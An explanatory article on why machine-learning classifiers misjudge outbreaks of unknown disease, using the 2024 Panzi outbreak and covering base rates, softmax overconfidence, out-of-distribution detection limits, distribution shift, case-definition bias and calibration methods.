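# AI classification and prediction in outbreaks of unknown disease

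## How outbreaks of unknown cause are investigated and where classifiers come in

An outbreak of unknown cause is a cluster of illness whose cause investigators have not yet established. The cause may be a virus, a bacterium, a poison or a counterfeit medicine, and sometimes several causes act at once. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Outbreak Toolkit*, a collection of forms and guides for field investigators, also includes known diseases in this category when they appear in an unusual place, spread in an unusual way or produce unusual symptoms.

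Health officials investigating a cluster of unexplained illness must judge who belongs to it, what the illness might be and whether it will spread, usually with little laboratory evidence. Developers now offer machine-learning models to help with each of these judgements. The models use data from ordinary fieldwork, which is the source of many of their problems.

### From the alert to the first measures

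*Defining Field Epidemiology*, part of a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists the usual ways an investigation begins: a doctor sees a strange pattern among patients, a surveillance system detects a rise in cases, a single case of a rare disease turns up, or worried members of the public get in touch. *Lesson 6* of the CDC's training course sets out the steps that follow. Investigators establish that there is an outbreak, verify the diagnosis, write a working case definition, search for cases systematically and describe them, and then form and test hypotheses. When the cause is unknown, they have no diagnosis to verify, so they must base the case definition on symptoms, place and dates.

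A case definition is the written set of criteria for counting a person as a suspected, probable or confirmed case. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a case definition, laboratory test or model separates cases from non-cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. "Any fever" is a sensitive definition for most epidemics but a very unspecific one, because it also includes people with flu. Requiring bleeding as well would exclude the people with flu, but it would also miss most people in the first days of a haemorrhagic fever.

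Investigators enter everyone who meets the case definition in the line list, a table with one row per patient and columns such as age, village, date of first symptoms, contacts and outcome. WHO's form for outbreaks of unknown cause has 462 variables, because nobody can say in advance which will matter. An outbreak may have far fewer patients than the form has variables. In *Investigating outbreaks of initially unknown aetiology in complex settings*, Perrocheau, Jephcott and colleagues (2023) reconstructed ten investigations in Africa and Asia from interviews and documents, and the smallest outbreak had about 30 cases.

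Investigators use the dates of onset to draw an epidemic curve, a chart of new cases per day or week. Freya Jephcott, a field epidemiologist at the University of Cambridge who worked on that review, says in *What “Mystery Outbreaks” Teach Us About Public Health* (Madad, 2026) that the curve's shape gives clues to whether the illness is infectious, how long it incubates and how many new cases each case leads to. These clues can be misleading. In Liberia in 2017, a group of people fell ill after a social event in what looked like food poisoning, and a study comparing the sick with the healthy seemed to confirm this by linking the illness to particular foods. The cause was a meningococcal bacterium, which passes from person to person and had probably spread among people who happened to share a meal.

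Samples of blood, urine or throat swabs go to a laboratory, which can test for one suspected agent or run a broad panel for many. Perrocheau and colleagues found that each approach worked at times, and that broad testing was more useful when symptoms were atypical. Nine of their ten investigations needed laboratory help from abroad. In Jephcott's view, a rough idea of how people are catching the illness is often enough for officials to start tracing contacts or treating water before the laboratory has an answer.

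### Why the early evidence conflicts

Rare diseases look like common ones, especially at the start. Jephcott told Madad that a person with Ebola may have much the same fever, malaise and loss of appetite as a person with typhoid, shigella or dengue, and that it can take quite a few cases before a distinct pattern emerges. Malnutrition or a second infection can also distort the pattern.

In five of the ten outbreaks that Perrocheau and colleagues studied, investigators first blamed the wrong disease. In Nigeria in 2010, doctors suspected meningitis and included fever in the case definition, but many of the sick children had no fever. The children had lead poisoning from informal gold mining. This matters for anyone training a model on such data, because a line list built on that definition would have left out children without fever and made meningitis look more likely than it was. In Angola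 in 2007, investigators instead rejected the correct cause, bromide in adulterated table salt. They had considered bromide early but discarded it because the patients did not match any published description of bromide poisoning.

Laboratory results can also mislead, so they do not automatically override these impressions. False negatives occur when samples are taken at the wrong time, refrigeration fails or the test was designed for a different agent, as seems to have happened early in the 2026 Ebola outbreak. Incidental positives are at least as troublesome. Laboratories found a high burden of other disease-causing agents in all ten outbreaks in the review. In one of them, in the Republic of the Congo, finding malaria parasites, which are widespread in the region, appears to have cut the investigation short, and the outbreak's cause is still unknown. Fear also skews which tests are done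 first. In Ethiopia, laboratories tested for yellow fever, Ebola and dengue before anyone requested a test for hepatitis A, which was the most likely explanation and turned out to be the cause.

### Panzi, 2024

Most of these difficulties occurred together in one outbreak in late 2024 in Panzi, a rural health zone in Kwango Province, in the south-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Panzi is about 48 hours by road from the capital, Kinshasa. On 29 November the health ministry alerted WHO to a rise in deaths there from an undiagnosed illness, mostly among young children. Some people abroad called it "Disease X", WHO's placeholder for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international epidemic. One expert, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, called the label "simply wrong and counterproductive".

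WHO's first public report on the event, *Undiagnosed disease* (8 December 2024), listed measles, influenza, acute pneumonia, COVID-19, malaria and a kidney complication of *E. coli* infection as possible causes. It added that more than one disease might be involved and that all the severe cases were malnourished. The province had no functioning laboratory, so samples had to go to Kinshasa. The zone also had no figures for its normal level of respiratory illness, so nobody could say how unusual several hundred coughing patients were. Meanwhile, response teams brought medicines, briefed health workers on masks, gloves and hand washing, and searched hospital registers for more cases.

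WHO's update of 27 December, which FluTrackers' *DRC* (2024), a thread on a disease-tracking forum, reproduces in full, gave a rather different picture.

| | To 5 December | To 16 December |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 406 | 891 |
| Deaths | 31 | 48 |
| Deaths as a share of cases | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Health areas with cases (of 30) | 9 | 25 |
| WHO's name for the event | Undiagnosed disease | Acute respiratory infections complicated by malaria |

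Cases more than doubled in eleven days, which WHO attributed mainly to the search for cases, since weekly deaths stayed fairly steady. The case definition covered anyone living in the zone since September with fever, cough, weakness and a runny nose, "with or without" one of several further symptoms, so the further symptoms excluded nobody. Even the four main symptoms cannot all have been required at the start, because only 57.8% of the first 406 patients had a runny nose. WHO said the totals reflected any febrile illness in Panzi. A forecasting model fitted to those totals without correction would have projected the growth of the search effort as growth of the outbreak.

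Of 88 rapid malaria tests done in the field, 55 were positive. The Kinshasa laboratory found common respiratory viruses in 64 of 89 samples, chiefly influenza A, rhinoviruses and the virus that causes COVID-19. A broader panel covering 18 pathogens, including some that cause haemorrhagic fevers, found malaria parasites in 17 of 26 samples. These results were open to interpretation. Health Policy Watch's *DRC* reported that an official of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had two working hypotheses: either severe malaria was killing children already weakened by hunger and a virus, or a virus was killing children already weakened by hunger and malaria. The health ministry announced on 17 December that the mystery was solved and the illness was severe malaria. WHO's update attributed the illness to a combination of seasonal respiratory viruses and malaria, made worse by acute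 malnutrition, and called the laboratory findings preliminary. UNICEF (2025) gave much the same account in January.

The malaria part of this attribution is weaker than the test results suggest. In *Previously Undiagnosed Disease “X” in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, Ko, Gitaka and colleagues (2025) used household surveys to show that 81 of 376 young children in Kwango (21.5%) had malaria parasites outside any reported outbreak. The rate among Panzi's patients was much higher, at 62%, although the surveys covered other years and only children under five. But an infected patient's illness may have another cause, and Ko and colleagues cite an estimate that malaria accounts for less than a third of fevers in infected African children under five. Faheem, Haroon‐Ul‐Rasheed and Samadi (2026), in *Mystery Disease X Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, also advise caution, because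 malaria, respiratory viruses and malnutrition are all endemic in the area. The number of deaths is also in doubt. Local authorities counted 143 in November alone, according to The Guardian's *DRC health ministry says mystery disease is ‘severe’ form of malaria*, about three times WHO's total for the whole period.

### How often the cause is familiar

The Panzi outbreak appears to have consisted of diseases that doctors in the region already knew. Jephcott told Madad that most outbreaks of unknown cause turn out to come from common or familiar pathogens that behave unusually or that the first tests missed, especially in poorer countries with many endemic infections and little money for investigation.

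The published record is consistent with Jephcott's statement but cannot prove it. In *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*, Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues (2025) collected news and web reports of 249 human outbreaks and looked for a diagnosis over the following three months. They found one for only 32. The causes were mostly ordinary, and norovirus was the most common. But ordinary causes are the easiest to test for, so the diagnosed outbreaks are not a fair sample of the rest. A three-month search will also miss late or unpublicised diagnoses. The word "pathogen" is a little narrow too, because three of the seven causes identified in the ten case studies by Perrocheau and colleagues were chemical poisonings. Jephcott's statement is best taken as the judgement of someone who has investigated many such events, with no firm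 percentage behind it.

A model that always predicted a familiar cause would probably be right most of the time, but it would be useless when the cause was unfamiliar, which is when the answer matters most.

### The three tasks given to models

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of categories, usually with a probability for each. It learns patterns from training data, which are past examples labeled with the correct category. In outbreak work, "model" can refer to tools that do three rather different jobs.

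The most obvious use of a classifier is to classify patients. The input is a patient's row in the line list, perhaps with a chest scan or blood values, and the output is a diagnosis or a decision on whether the person is a case. Perrocheau and colleagues say such software may eventually speed up identification, but that its success depends on the quality of the case description. Poor descriptions were among the main obstacles in their ten investigations.

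Other models classify reports from news sites, social media and local rumours to find those that may signal an outbreak. These sources produce far more text than any health agency can read. EPIWATCH, the system used in the study by Honeyman and colleagues, gathers such reports in many languages with the help of artificial intelligence. In August 2022 it detected a cluster of pneumonia in Argentina, caused by *Legionella* bacteria, days before the authorities there notified WHO. But for 43% of the human outbreaks in the study, the reports did not describe the symptoms well enough for the researchers to name even a broad syndrome.

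The remaining job is to predict how many cases there will be next month, and where. A model that does this produces a number or a range, so it is not strictly a classifier, but it depends on the same line list. It needs quantities such as the incubation period and the time between one person's symptoms and those of the person they infect. The review *Global approaches to infectious disease surveillance and modeling* (2026) notes that early cases are often too few to estimate these quantities precisely, and that they are skewed towards severe illness because people with mild symptoms go unnoticed.

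All three jobs need examples with known answers, and outbreaks of unknown cause supply few. Honeyman and colleagues found that 40% of outbreaks in high-income countries were diagnosed, compared with 11% elsewhere. Training data drawn from solved outbreaks will therefore over-represent places with good laboratories and diseases that have a test.

### Base rates and kinds of uncertainty

How far to trust a classifier's alarm depends on more than its sensitivity and specificity. It also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people being judged, before any test or model is applied. The share of flagged patients who really have the disease is

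(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Suppose a classifier for a rare haemorrhagic fever has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and is used on 10,000 patients with fever. If 1% of them have the disease, the classifier correctly flags 90 of the 100 cases and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 patients, so only about 15% of the patients it flags have the disease. If an epidemic raises the base rate to 20%, the same classifier flags 1,800 true cases and 400 other patients, and about 82% of those it flags have the disease. In a new outbreak, investigators don't know the base rate, and they can't measure sensitivity for a disease that has no confirmed cases.

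A model's answer may also be uncertain in two ways that call for different remedies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and shrinks as data come in. For example, more samples and better records might have settled whether malaria or influenza killed the children of Panzi. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains however much anyone learns about the disease. One patient may infect nobody and the next may infect ten, so even a forecaster who knew the average exactly could not say how large a cluster of five cases will be in a month.

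How much of a classifier's uncertainty is due to chance, rather than to a lack of data, depends on what investigators record. If typhoid and Ebola produce the same symptoms on the second day of illness, more records of symptoms will not separate them, and the difference will look random to a model that has only symptoms. Adding a blood test result removes much of that apparent randomness. An official given only a probability of 60% cannot tell whether to look for more patients, order a different test or accept that the question is still open.

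## Why a classifier misjudges a disease it was not trained on

A standard classifier is a known-class classifier, meaning that it must choose among the diseases in its training data and cannot answer "none of these". If it gives a 60% probability of typhoid, that figure applies only if the patient has one of those diseases. If the patient has some other disease, every diagnosis the classifier can return is wrong, and it may still return one with a probability above 99%.

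### How scores become probabilities

Most neural-network classifiers end with a softmax layer. The earlier layers turn the patient's data into one score per disease, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax layer then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of a disease = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all diseases on the list.

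The classifier divides the exponential of each disease's score by the total of the exponentials, so the probabilities always add up to one. Suppose it covers malaria, typhoid and dengue, and a patient's scores are 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which total 58.3, so malaria gets 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94%. If the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, malaria gets 99.7%. The same scores would give the same probabilities even if the patient had lead poisoning or a virus that nobody has described.

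The percentages depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give malaria 94%, so the output doesn't distinguish a patient who matches malaria well from one who matches it poorly but matches typhoid and dengue even worse. The raw scores don't reliably distinguish them either, because the usual training objective also depends only on the differences. The 94% can still be accurate as the proportion of malaria cases among patients who have these findings and one of the three diseases.

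### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network, the ReLU network, produces confident probabilities for inputs very unlike its training data. The units in a ReLU network replace negative numbers with zero. As a result, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every score is a straight-line function of the input.

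The proof multiplies an input by a larger and larger factor. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, each score changes at a constant rate, and the score with the highest rate gains a lead over the others that grows without limit. The softmax layer turns a lead of 3 points into odds of 20 to 1 and a lead of 7 points into odds of about 1,100 to 1, so the probability of one class approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have scores with identical slopes. Identical slopes would hardly ever occur in a normally trained network.

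Hein and colleagues also tested this by multiplying images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor needed was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on other kinds of image. Refusing to classify whenever confidence is low would not catch these inputs.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, scores fade with distance from the training examples, so the class probabilities become nearly equal far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably built extra class also stops confidence in the original classes from rising without limit.

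The theorem is less relevant to patients because it applies only to inputs that can grow indefinitely, whereas body temperature has a narrow range and most symptoms are recorded as yes or no. If a clinical model receives such an extreme input, the most likely cause is probably a data error, such as a blood count entered in the wrong unit. A new disease is more likely to cause fever and cough, which put the patient well within the range of the training data.

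Experiments on ordinary images are closer to that situation. When Hein and colleagues showed letters to the network that had learned digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was 82%, compared with 99% on real digits. The lower confidence was some indication that an image was unfamiliar, but 82% is still high when every digit the network could choose was wrong.

### Why a new disease can look familiar

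A classifier learns only the features that separate the categories it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to distinguish cats from dogs that then receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the model may confidently label it a cat or a dog, although it looks like neither.

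In one experiment, a network learned to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks and was then shown dogs. The distance of each image from the training images in the network's internal representation barely separated the dogs from the familiar images, scoring 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them in much the same way. Similarly, learning to separate malaria, typhoid and dengue doesn't require a model to use a sign that is equally rare in all three, even if that sign would identify the new disease.

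A classifier's uncertainty about which known label is right is also a poor measure of whether a disease is new. If a child has both malaria and influenza, as a patient in Panzi plausibly could, the classifier might split its probability between them even though it was trained on both. It might also assign a 94% probability of malaria to a patient with a new disease that resembles severe malaria. Li and colleagues found both errors in image models. Familiar images that contained several objects produced high uncertainty, and common uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar images only slightly better than chance, at about 0.6. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images as familiar, more than 60% of unfamiliar images were also accepted, on average across 14 models.

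### Adding an "unknown disease" hypothesis

The obvious repair is to put "unknown disease" on the list and let Bayes' rule decide. Bayes' rule combines a prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before anyone looks at the patient, with a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing such findings if the hypothesis is true. The probability of an unknown disease after seeing the findings is

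(prior of unknown × likelihood under unknown) ÷ [(prior of unknown × likelihood under unknown) + (prior of known × likelihood under known)].

Suppose the prior probability of an unknown disease is 1%, and the patient's findings have a likelihood of 0.001 under the known diseases. If their likelihood under the unknown disease is 0.05, the probability that the patient has it is 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.00099), or 34%. If that likelihood is 0.005, the probability is 5%. An official might well order special tests at 34% and send the patient home at 5%, but the two figures differ only because of a guess about the symptoms of a disease that nobody has described. The prior is uncertain too, but records of past outbreaks give at least some basis for estimating it.

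Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues (2020) made such a guess explicit in DUDE, a system described in *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled*. They used emergency-department records from Salt Lake County, Utah, for patients with flu-like illness who had tested negative for four common groups of respiratory virus. DUDE compares 65 findings in recent patients with the same findings in patients from earlier in the year. For the unknown disease, it treats every rate of each finding, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely.

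This is a strong assumption, although it sounds neutral. Under it, bluish skin is as likely as a runny nose to be common in the new disease. For a single patient, each yes-or-no finding has a probability of one half, so any particular combination of ten findings has a likelihood of about 0.001, and any combination of twenty about 0.000001. The strength of the evidence for an unknown disease therefore depends partly on which findings the form includes and how many.

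DUDE did respond to a real outbreak when the researchers ran it on past data. Enterovirus D68, which can cause severe breathing trouble in children, reached Utah in 2014. Officials at a local children's hospital had suspected the virus by 8 September, and the figure that Aronis and colleagues describe as the odds of an unmodeled disease passed 1 on 14 September. Strictly, this figure is a Bayes factor, meaning how many times more probable the data are with an unknown disease than without one. It equals the odds only if an unknown disease was as likely as not to begin with. With a prior of 1%, the factor would have to pass 99 before an unknown disease became more likely than not. It rose steeply after 14 September, so reaching that level may not have taken much longer.

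The researchers also tried using only the 30% most unusual patients. This version found outbreaks sooner when they hid a known disease, such as influenza, from the system and treated it as new, but it missed the enterovirus outbreak.

A later system from the same group, ILI Tracker, avoids guessing at the unknown disease's symptoms. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* (Aronis, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system calculates each day how probable the patients' findings are under the known diseases. It flags the day if that probability is lower than on any of the previous 60 days. But a low probability shows only that the known diseases fit badly, which could also happen because a hospital has changed its forms. A bad fit also isn't always evidence for the new disease. If the new disease lowers white-cell counts, a patient with an extremely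 high count fits the known diseases badly and the new one even worse. Li and colleagues make the general point that comparing a familiar explanation with an unfamiliar one requires the likelihood under each, however well a model estimates the one for familiar data.

Developers can instead train a classifier with an extra category filled with examples of "something else", but they have to guess which examples to use. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra category. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. ILI Tracker also has an "other" category, but it covers known conditions such as injuries and heart trouble, which a new respiratory virus would not resemble.

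### When detection can be learned

Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when such a method can come with a guarantee. In their set-up, an algorithm is trained only on examples of known classes and is then applied to a mixture of known and unknown classes in an unknown proportion. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest error its family of models can achieve as the number of training examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every unknown class within a stated range of possibilities.

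If nothing is assumed about the unknown disease or how common it is, no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn the rule that makes the fewest errors, except in trivial cases. The main obstacle is overlap, where a known and an unknown disease can produce the same input. Suppose some patients with a new disease are indistinguishable from malaria patients on the second day of illness. Calling all of these patients malaria gives the fewest errors if the new disease is rare, but calling them all unknown is better if it is common. The training data contain no examples of the new disease, so they are the same either way. The algorithm must therefore return the same rule in both situations, and that rule is wrong in at least one of them.

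Detection can fail even without overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for families of models that have limited complexity and can accept infinitely many inputs as known. Roughly, a finite set of training examples always leaves gaps, and an unknown class may lie in any of them. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), has similar impossibility results for systems that only rank inputs from most to least familiar, so leaving out the alarm threshold does not solve the problem.

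Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, given a suitable family of models. One is that there are finitely many possible inputs, with no overlap between known and unknown ones. Another is that a minimum distance separates known inputs from unknown ones. A checklist of 65 yes-or-no findings has finitely many combinations, about 37 quintillion, but patients with different diseases do overlap in the first days of a fever, when Ebola resembles typhoid.

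Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs is not enough to guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart, even with no restriction on the models and no fixed limit on the number of training examples. They also identified more conditions under which detection can be learned, and they suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data often meet conditions of this kind. Consistent with this, *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports that a measure of uncertainty separated known from unknown inputs well until the two overlapped.

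These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work for every new disease. A detector may still catch a particular new disease, and a disease with a striking combination of symptoms might be easy to flag. But nobody can check beforehand whether the next disease will be easy to flag.

### What an outbreak changes in the data

A classifier can also misjudge diseases that were in its training data. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. The right correction depends on what has changed.

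Sometimes the mix of patients and symptoms changes, but any given set of findings still points to the same diseases as before. Statisticians call this feature shift or covariate shift. For example, a model trained on patients at a city hospital might later be used on malnourished children from villages. It may have learned the relationship between findings and diseases poorly for patients who were rare in its training data.

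In label shift, the frequency of each disease changes but its symptoms stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends this assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) applies it to a dengue classifier that uses data such as temperature, vomiting and white-cell count. When an outbreak begins, dengue patients have the same symptoms as before, but a larger share of patients have dengue, so the classifier's estimates of the probability of dengue are too low.

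If officials know how common the disease has become, they can correct the model's output without retraining it. Suppose 10% of the training patients had dengue (odds of 1 to 9), and an outbreak raises the share to 40% (odds of 2 to 3). The odds of dengue are now six times as high, so officials multiply each patient's odds by six. If the model gives a patient a 30% chance of dengue, the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 18 to 7, which is a 72% chance.

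Finding the new frequency is harder. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that detecting such a shift directly requires confirmed diagnoses, which are scarce. Some methods estimate the new frequency from undiagnosed patients, but they assume that the symptoms have stayed the same. Even a correct estimate doesn't help a model recognize a disease it has never seen, because that disease had a frequency of zero in training, and multiplying a probability of zero by any correction still gives zero.

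The hardest case is concept shift, in which the link between findings and disease changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a virus that mutates and causes different symptoms, and notes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. The correct label for the same findings can also change. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), some hazy patches on chest X-rays that doctors would once have labeled bacterial pneumonia might count as COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020.

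Terminology for the shift caused by an entirely new disease varies. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) includes unseen classes under feature shift, while Li and colleagues call this semantic shift. The kinds of shift are hard to separate in a real outbreak because a new respiratory disease brings new combinations of symptoms, reduces known diseases' share of cases, and changes which disease a cough probably indicates.

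### How a case definition limits the labels

A model needs data from newly diagnosed patients to adapt to any of these changes. Officials use the case definition to decide whom to test, so it determines which patients get a label. *Coronavirus Disease-19* reproduces the WHO definition of a suspected case from 16 March 2020. A patient with fever and a cough qualified after travel to an area with local transmission, or after contact with a known case. Without either, the patient had to be ill enough to need hospital care and have no other diagnosis that fully explained the illness. The definition did not mention loss of smell, which later proved a useful clue.

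A mildly ill person infected by a stranger on a bus does not meet a case definition that requires travel or known contact, so under a strict testing policy that person is not swabbed. If developers leave untested people out of the training data, the model has no examples of mild infection without travel or known contact. If they count untested people as healthy, the model learns that such infections hardly ever happen. It will then reproduce the case definition, and its accuracy will look excellent when the developers check it against labels collected in the same way.

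*COVID-19*, a report on a care-home outbreak in the Dutch province of Limburg in March 2020, explains that the travel criterion in the national case definition did not list nearby Heinsberg, Germany, as an area with local transmission. Doctors following the definition could have dismissed true cases, so the province added travel to Heinsberg and counted any respiratory symptom or slight fever among the home's residents.

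The requirement for "no other diagnosis" creates a different gap by excluding patients with two infections. *SARS-CoV-2 testing and infection control strategies in European paediatric emergency departments* reports that two Spanish hospitals and one Polish hospital at first did not treat children as suspected cases if they had another confirmed respiratory infection. Their early records would have contained few double infections, so a model trained on them could have learned that a positive influenza test rules out COVID-19. All three hospitals had dropped the rule by April 2020.

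*Surveillance for probable COVID-19 using structured data in the electronic medical record* reports test results from one week of April 2020 at the Cleveland Clinic in the United States. Among tested patients, 16 of the 167 who met the definition of a probable case were positive (10%), as were 5 of the 35 who did not meet it (14%). The numbers are too small to establish which rate was really higher, and doctors may have had particular reasons to test those 35. But the results do show that some infected patients did not meet the definition.

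Case definitions also change, and with them the meaning of the labels. *Limitations of COVID-19 testing and case data* counts at least six revisions of China's national guidelines between 22 January and 12 February 2020. The last revision included mild cases diagnosed without a laboratory test and added more than 15,000 cases in a day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*. A model that treats "case" as one category throughout that period would mix different groups of patients. Combining data from different countries causes a similar problem. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 36% of the countries excluded people without symptoms from routine testing, while others tested them freely or under certain conditions.

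ILI Tracker had the same problem with familiar diseases. Its model leaves out age because doctors tested some age groups more than others. The evaluation of its accuracy for influenza counted untested patients as negative, and the paper acknowledges that some of them probably had influenza. If a hospital also uses a model's output to choose whom to test, the cases the model tends to miss will also be missed in the next set of training data.

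### False alarms when novel events are rare

Suppose someone does build a detector of novel events as good as the haemorrhagic-fever classifier in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The base rate is far lower here, with only 5 of 10,000 news and clinic reports describing something new. The detector flags 4 or 5 of those, along with about 500 of the others, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real.

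Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add less than one true alarm on average and would not remove any false ones. The specificity would have to be about 99.95% for half of the alarms to be real. Developers can estimate specificity from the large supply of ordinary reports, but they can only estimate sensitivity from past events used as proxies for the next one.

Daily monitoring also produces false alarms. Under ILI Tracker's rule, each day would have a 1 in 61 chance of looking worse than the previous 60 even if nothing about the patients changed, which comes to about six false alarms a year. Aronis and colleagues therefore look for runs of unusual days.

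Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on how much work it takes to check each one. An analyst who spends five minutes on each could clear them in about 42 hours, but no health ministry could send out 500 field teams. If a second check had the same sensitivity and specificity, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would keep about 4 of the true alarms and cut the false ones from 500 to 25. Roughly 1 in 7 of the remaining alarms would then be real. But two models given the same news report tend to make the same mistakes, so a phone call to the clinic would probably remove more false alarms than a second model.

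## Methods that let a classifier state its uncertainty

Developers can adjust a classifier's probabilities, let it decline to answer, or have it return a list of possible diagnoses. Almost all of these methods use data from patients with confirmed diagnoses to set how much uncertainty the classifier reports. Early in an outbreak of a new disease there are no such patients, so most of the methods' guarantees fail, for reasons that differ by method.

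### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 100 patients an 80% probability of malaria, about 80 of them should have malaria. To check this, developers sort patients with known diagnoses into bins by stated probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct diagnoses. A chart of these pairs is called a reliability diagram, and the average gap, weighted by bin size, is the expected calibration error. For example, if a classifier states 90% for half its patients and is right for 80% of them, and states 60% for the rest and is right for 60%, the gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 5 points.

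Neural networks often do badly on this check. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer classification errors, and that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. Developers divide every score by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax layer, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes. They choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit the known diagnoses. In the earlier example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 gave malaria 94%. A temperature of 2 turns them into 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers malaria to 74%. The diseases stay in the same order, so the diagnosis doesn't change.

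A classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a classifier that diagnoses about 70% of patients correctly and reports 70% confidence every time is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor judge which patients' diagnoses are more likely to be wrong.

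Calibration also holds only for patients like those whose data were used to set the temperature. Suppose a classifier states 80% confidence for a group of patients and is right about 80% of them. If an unlisted disease then accounts for a fifth of the group, the classifier misdiagnoses that entire fifth. It is still right about 80% of the others, so only 64% of the group's diagnoses are correct. A higher temperature could lower the stated confidence to 64%, but it would also lower the confidence for patients who have a listed disease such as malaria. Developers could also choose that temperature only after learning how many diagnoses were wrong.

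### Ensembles and Bayesian models

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. A Bayesian model uses many possible settings of one network and weights each by how well it fits the data. Both methods average the resulting predictions to get a final probability, and how much those predictions disagree helps indicate how uncertain the classification is.

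Suppose two networks each give a patient a 50% probability of malaria and 50% of typhoid. In a second pair, one network gives malaria 100% and the other gives typhoid 100%. Both pairs average 50–50. The first pair's identical, evenly split predictions suggest that the findings are ambiguous, which is aleatoric uncertainty, while the second pair's conflicting predictions suggest epistemic uncertainty. Developers usually separate the two kinds of uncertainty using entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. They compute the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference measures the disagreement between the networks, which is zero for the first pair and as large as possible for the second.

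Neither method is guaranteed to flag a new disease. Developers hope that networks which agree about familiar patients will disagree about unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues argue that this becomes less likely as the training data grow, because more data leave less room for disagreement. They fitted a Bayesian final layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. As they added training images, the range of plausible settings for that layer narrowed and the model became worse at spotting unfamiliar images, until it was about as poor as a single network. Likewise, the networks in an ensemble trained on millions of malaria, typhoid and dengue patients might agree almost perfectly about a patient who has none of the three.

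*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes another way to divide uncertainty, into vacuity (a lack of evidence) and dissonance (conflicting evidence), which clinicians may find easier to use. A new disease could produce either kind, or neither if the evidence is misleadingly clear.

### Out-of-distribution scores and open-set recognition

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags any input whose score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability, where a low value counts as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues note that this score remains competitive with more elaborate ones.

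The energy score uses the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, which the softmax layer divides out. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a sum of 58.3, while raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 give about 0.003. Softmax gives malaria 94% in both cases, but the energy score rates the second patient as much less familiar. This helps only if unfamiliar patients get low raw scores, which ordinary training does not ensure.

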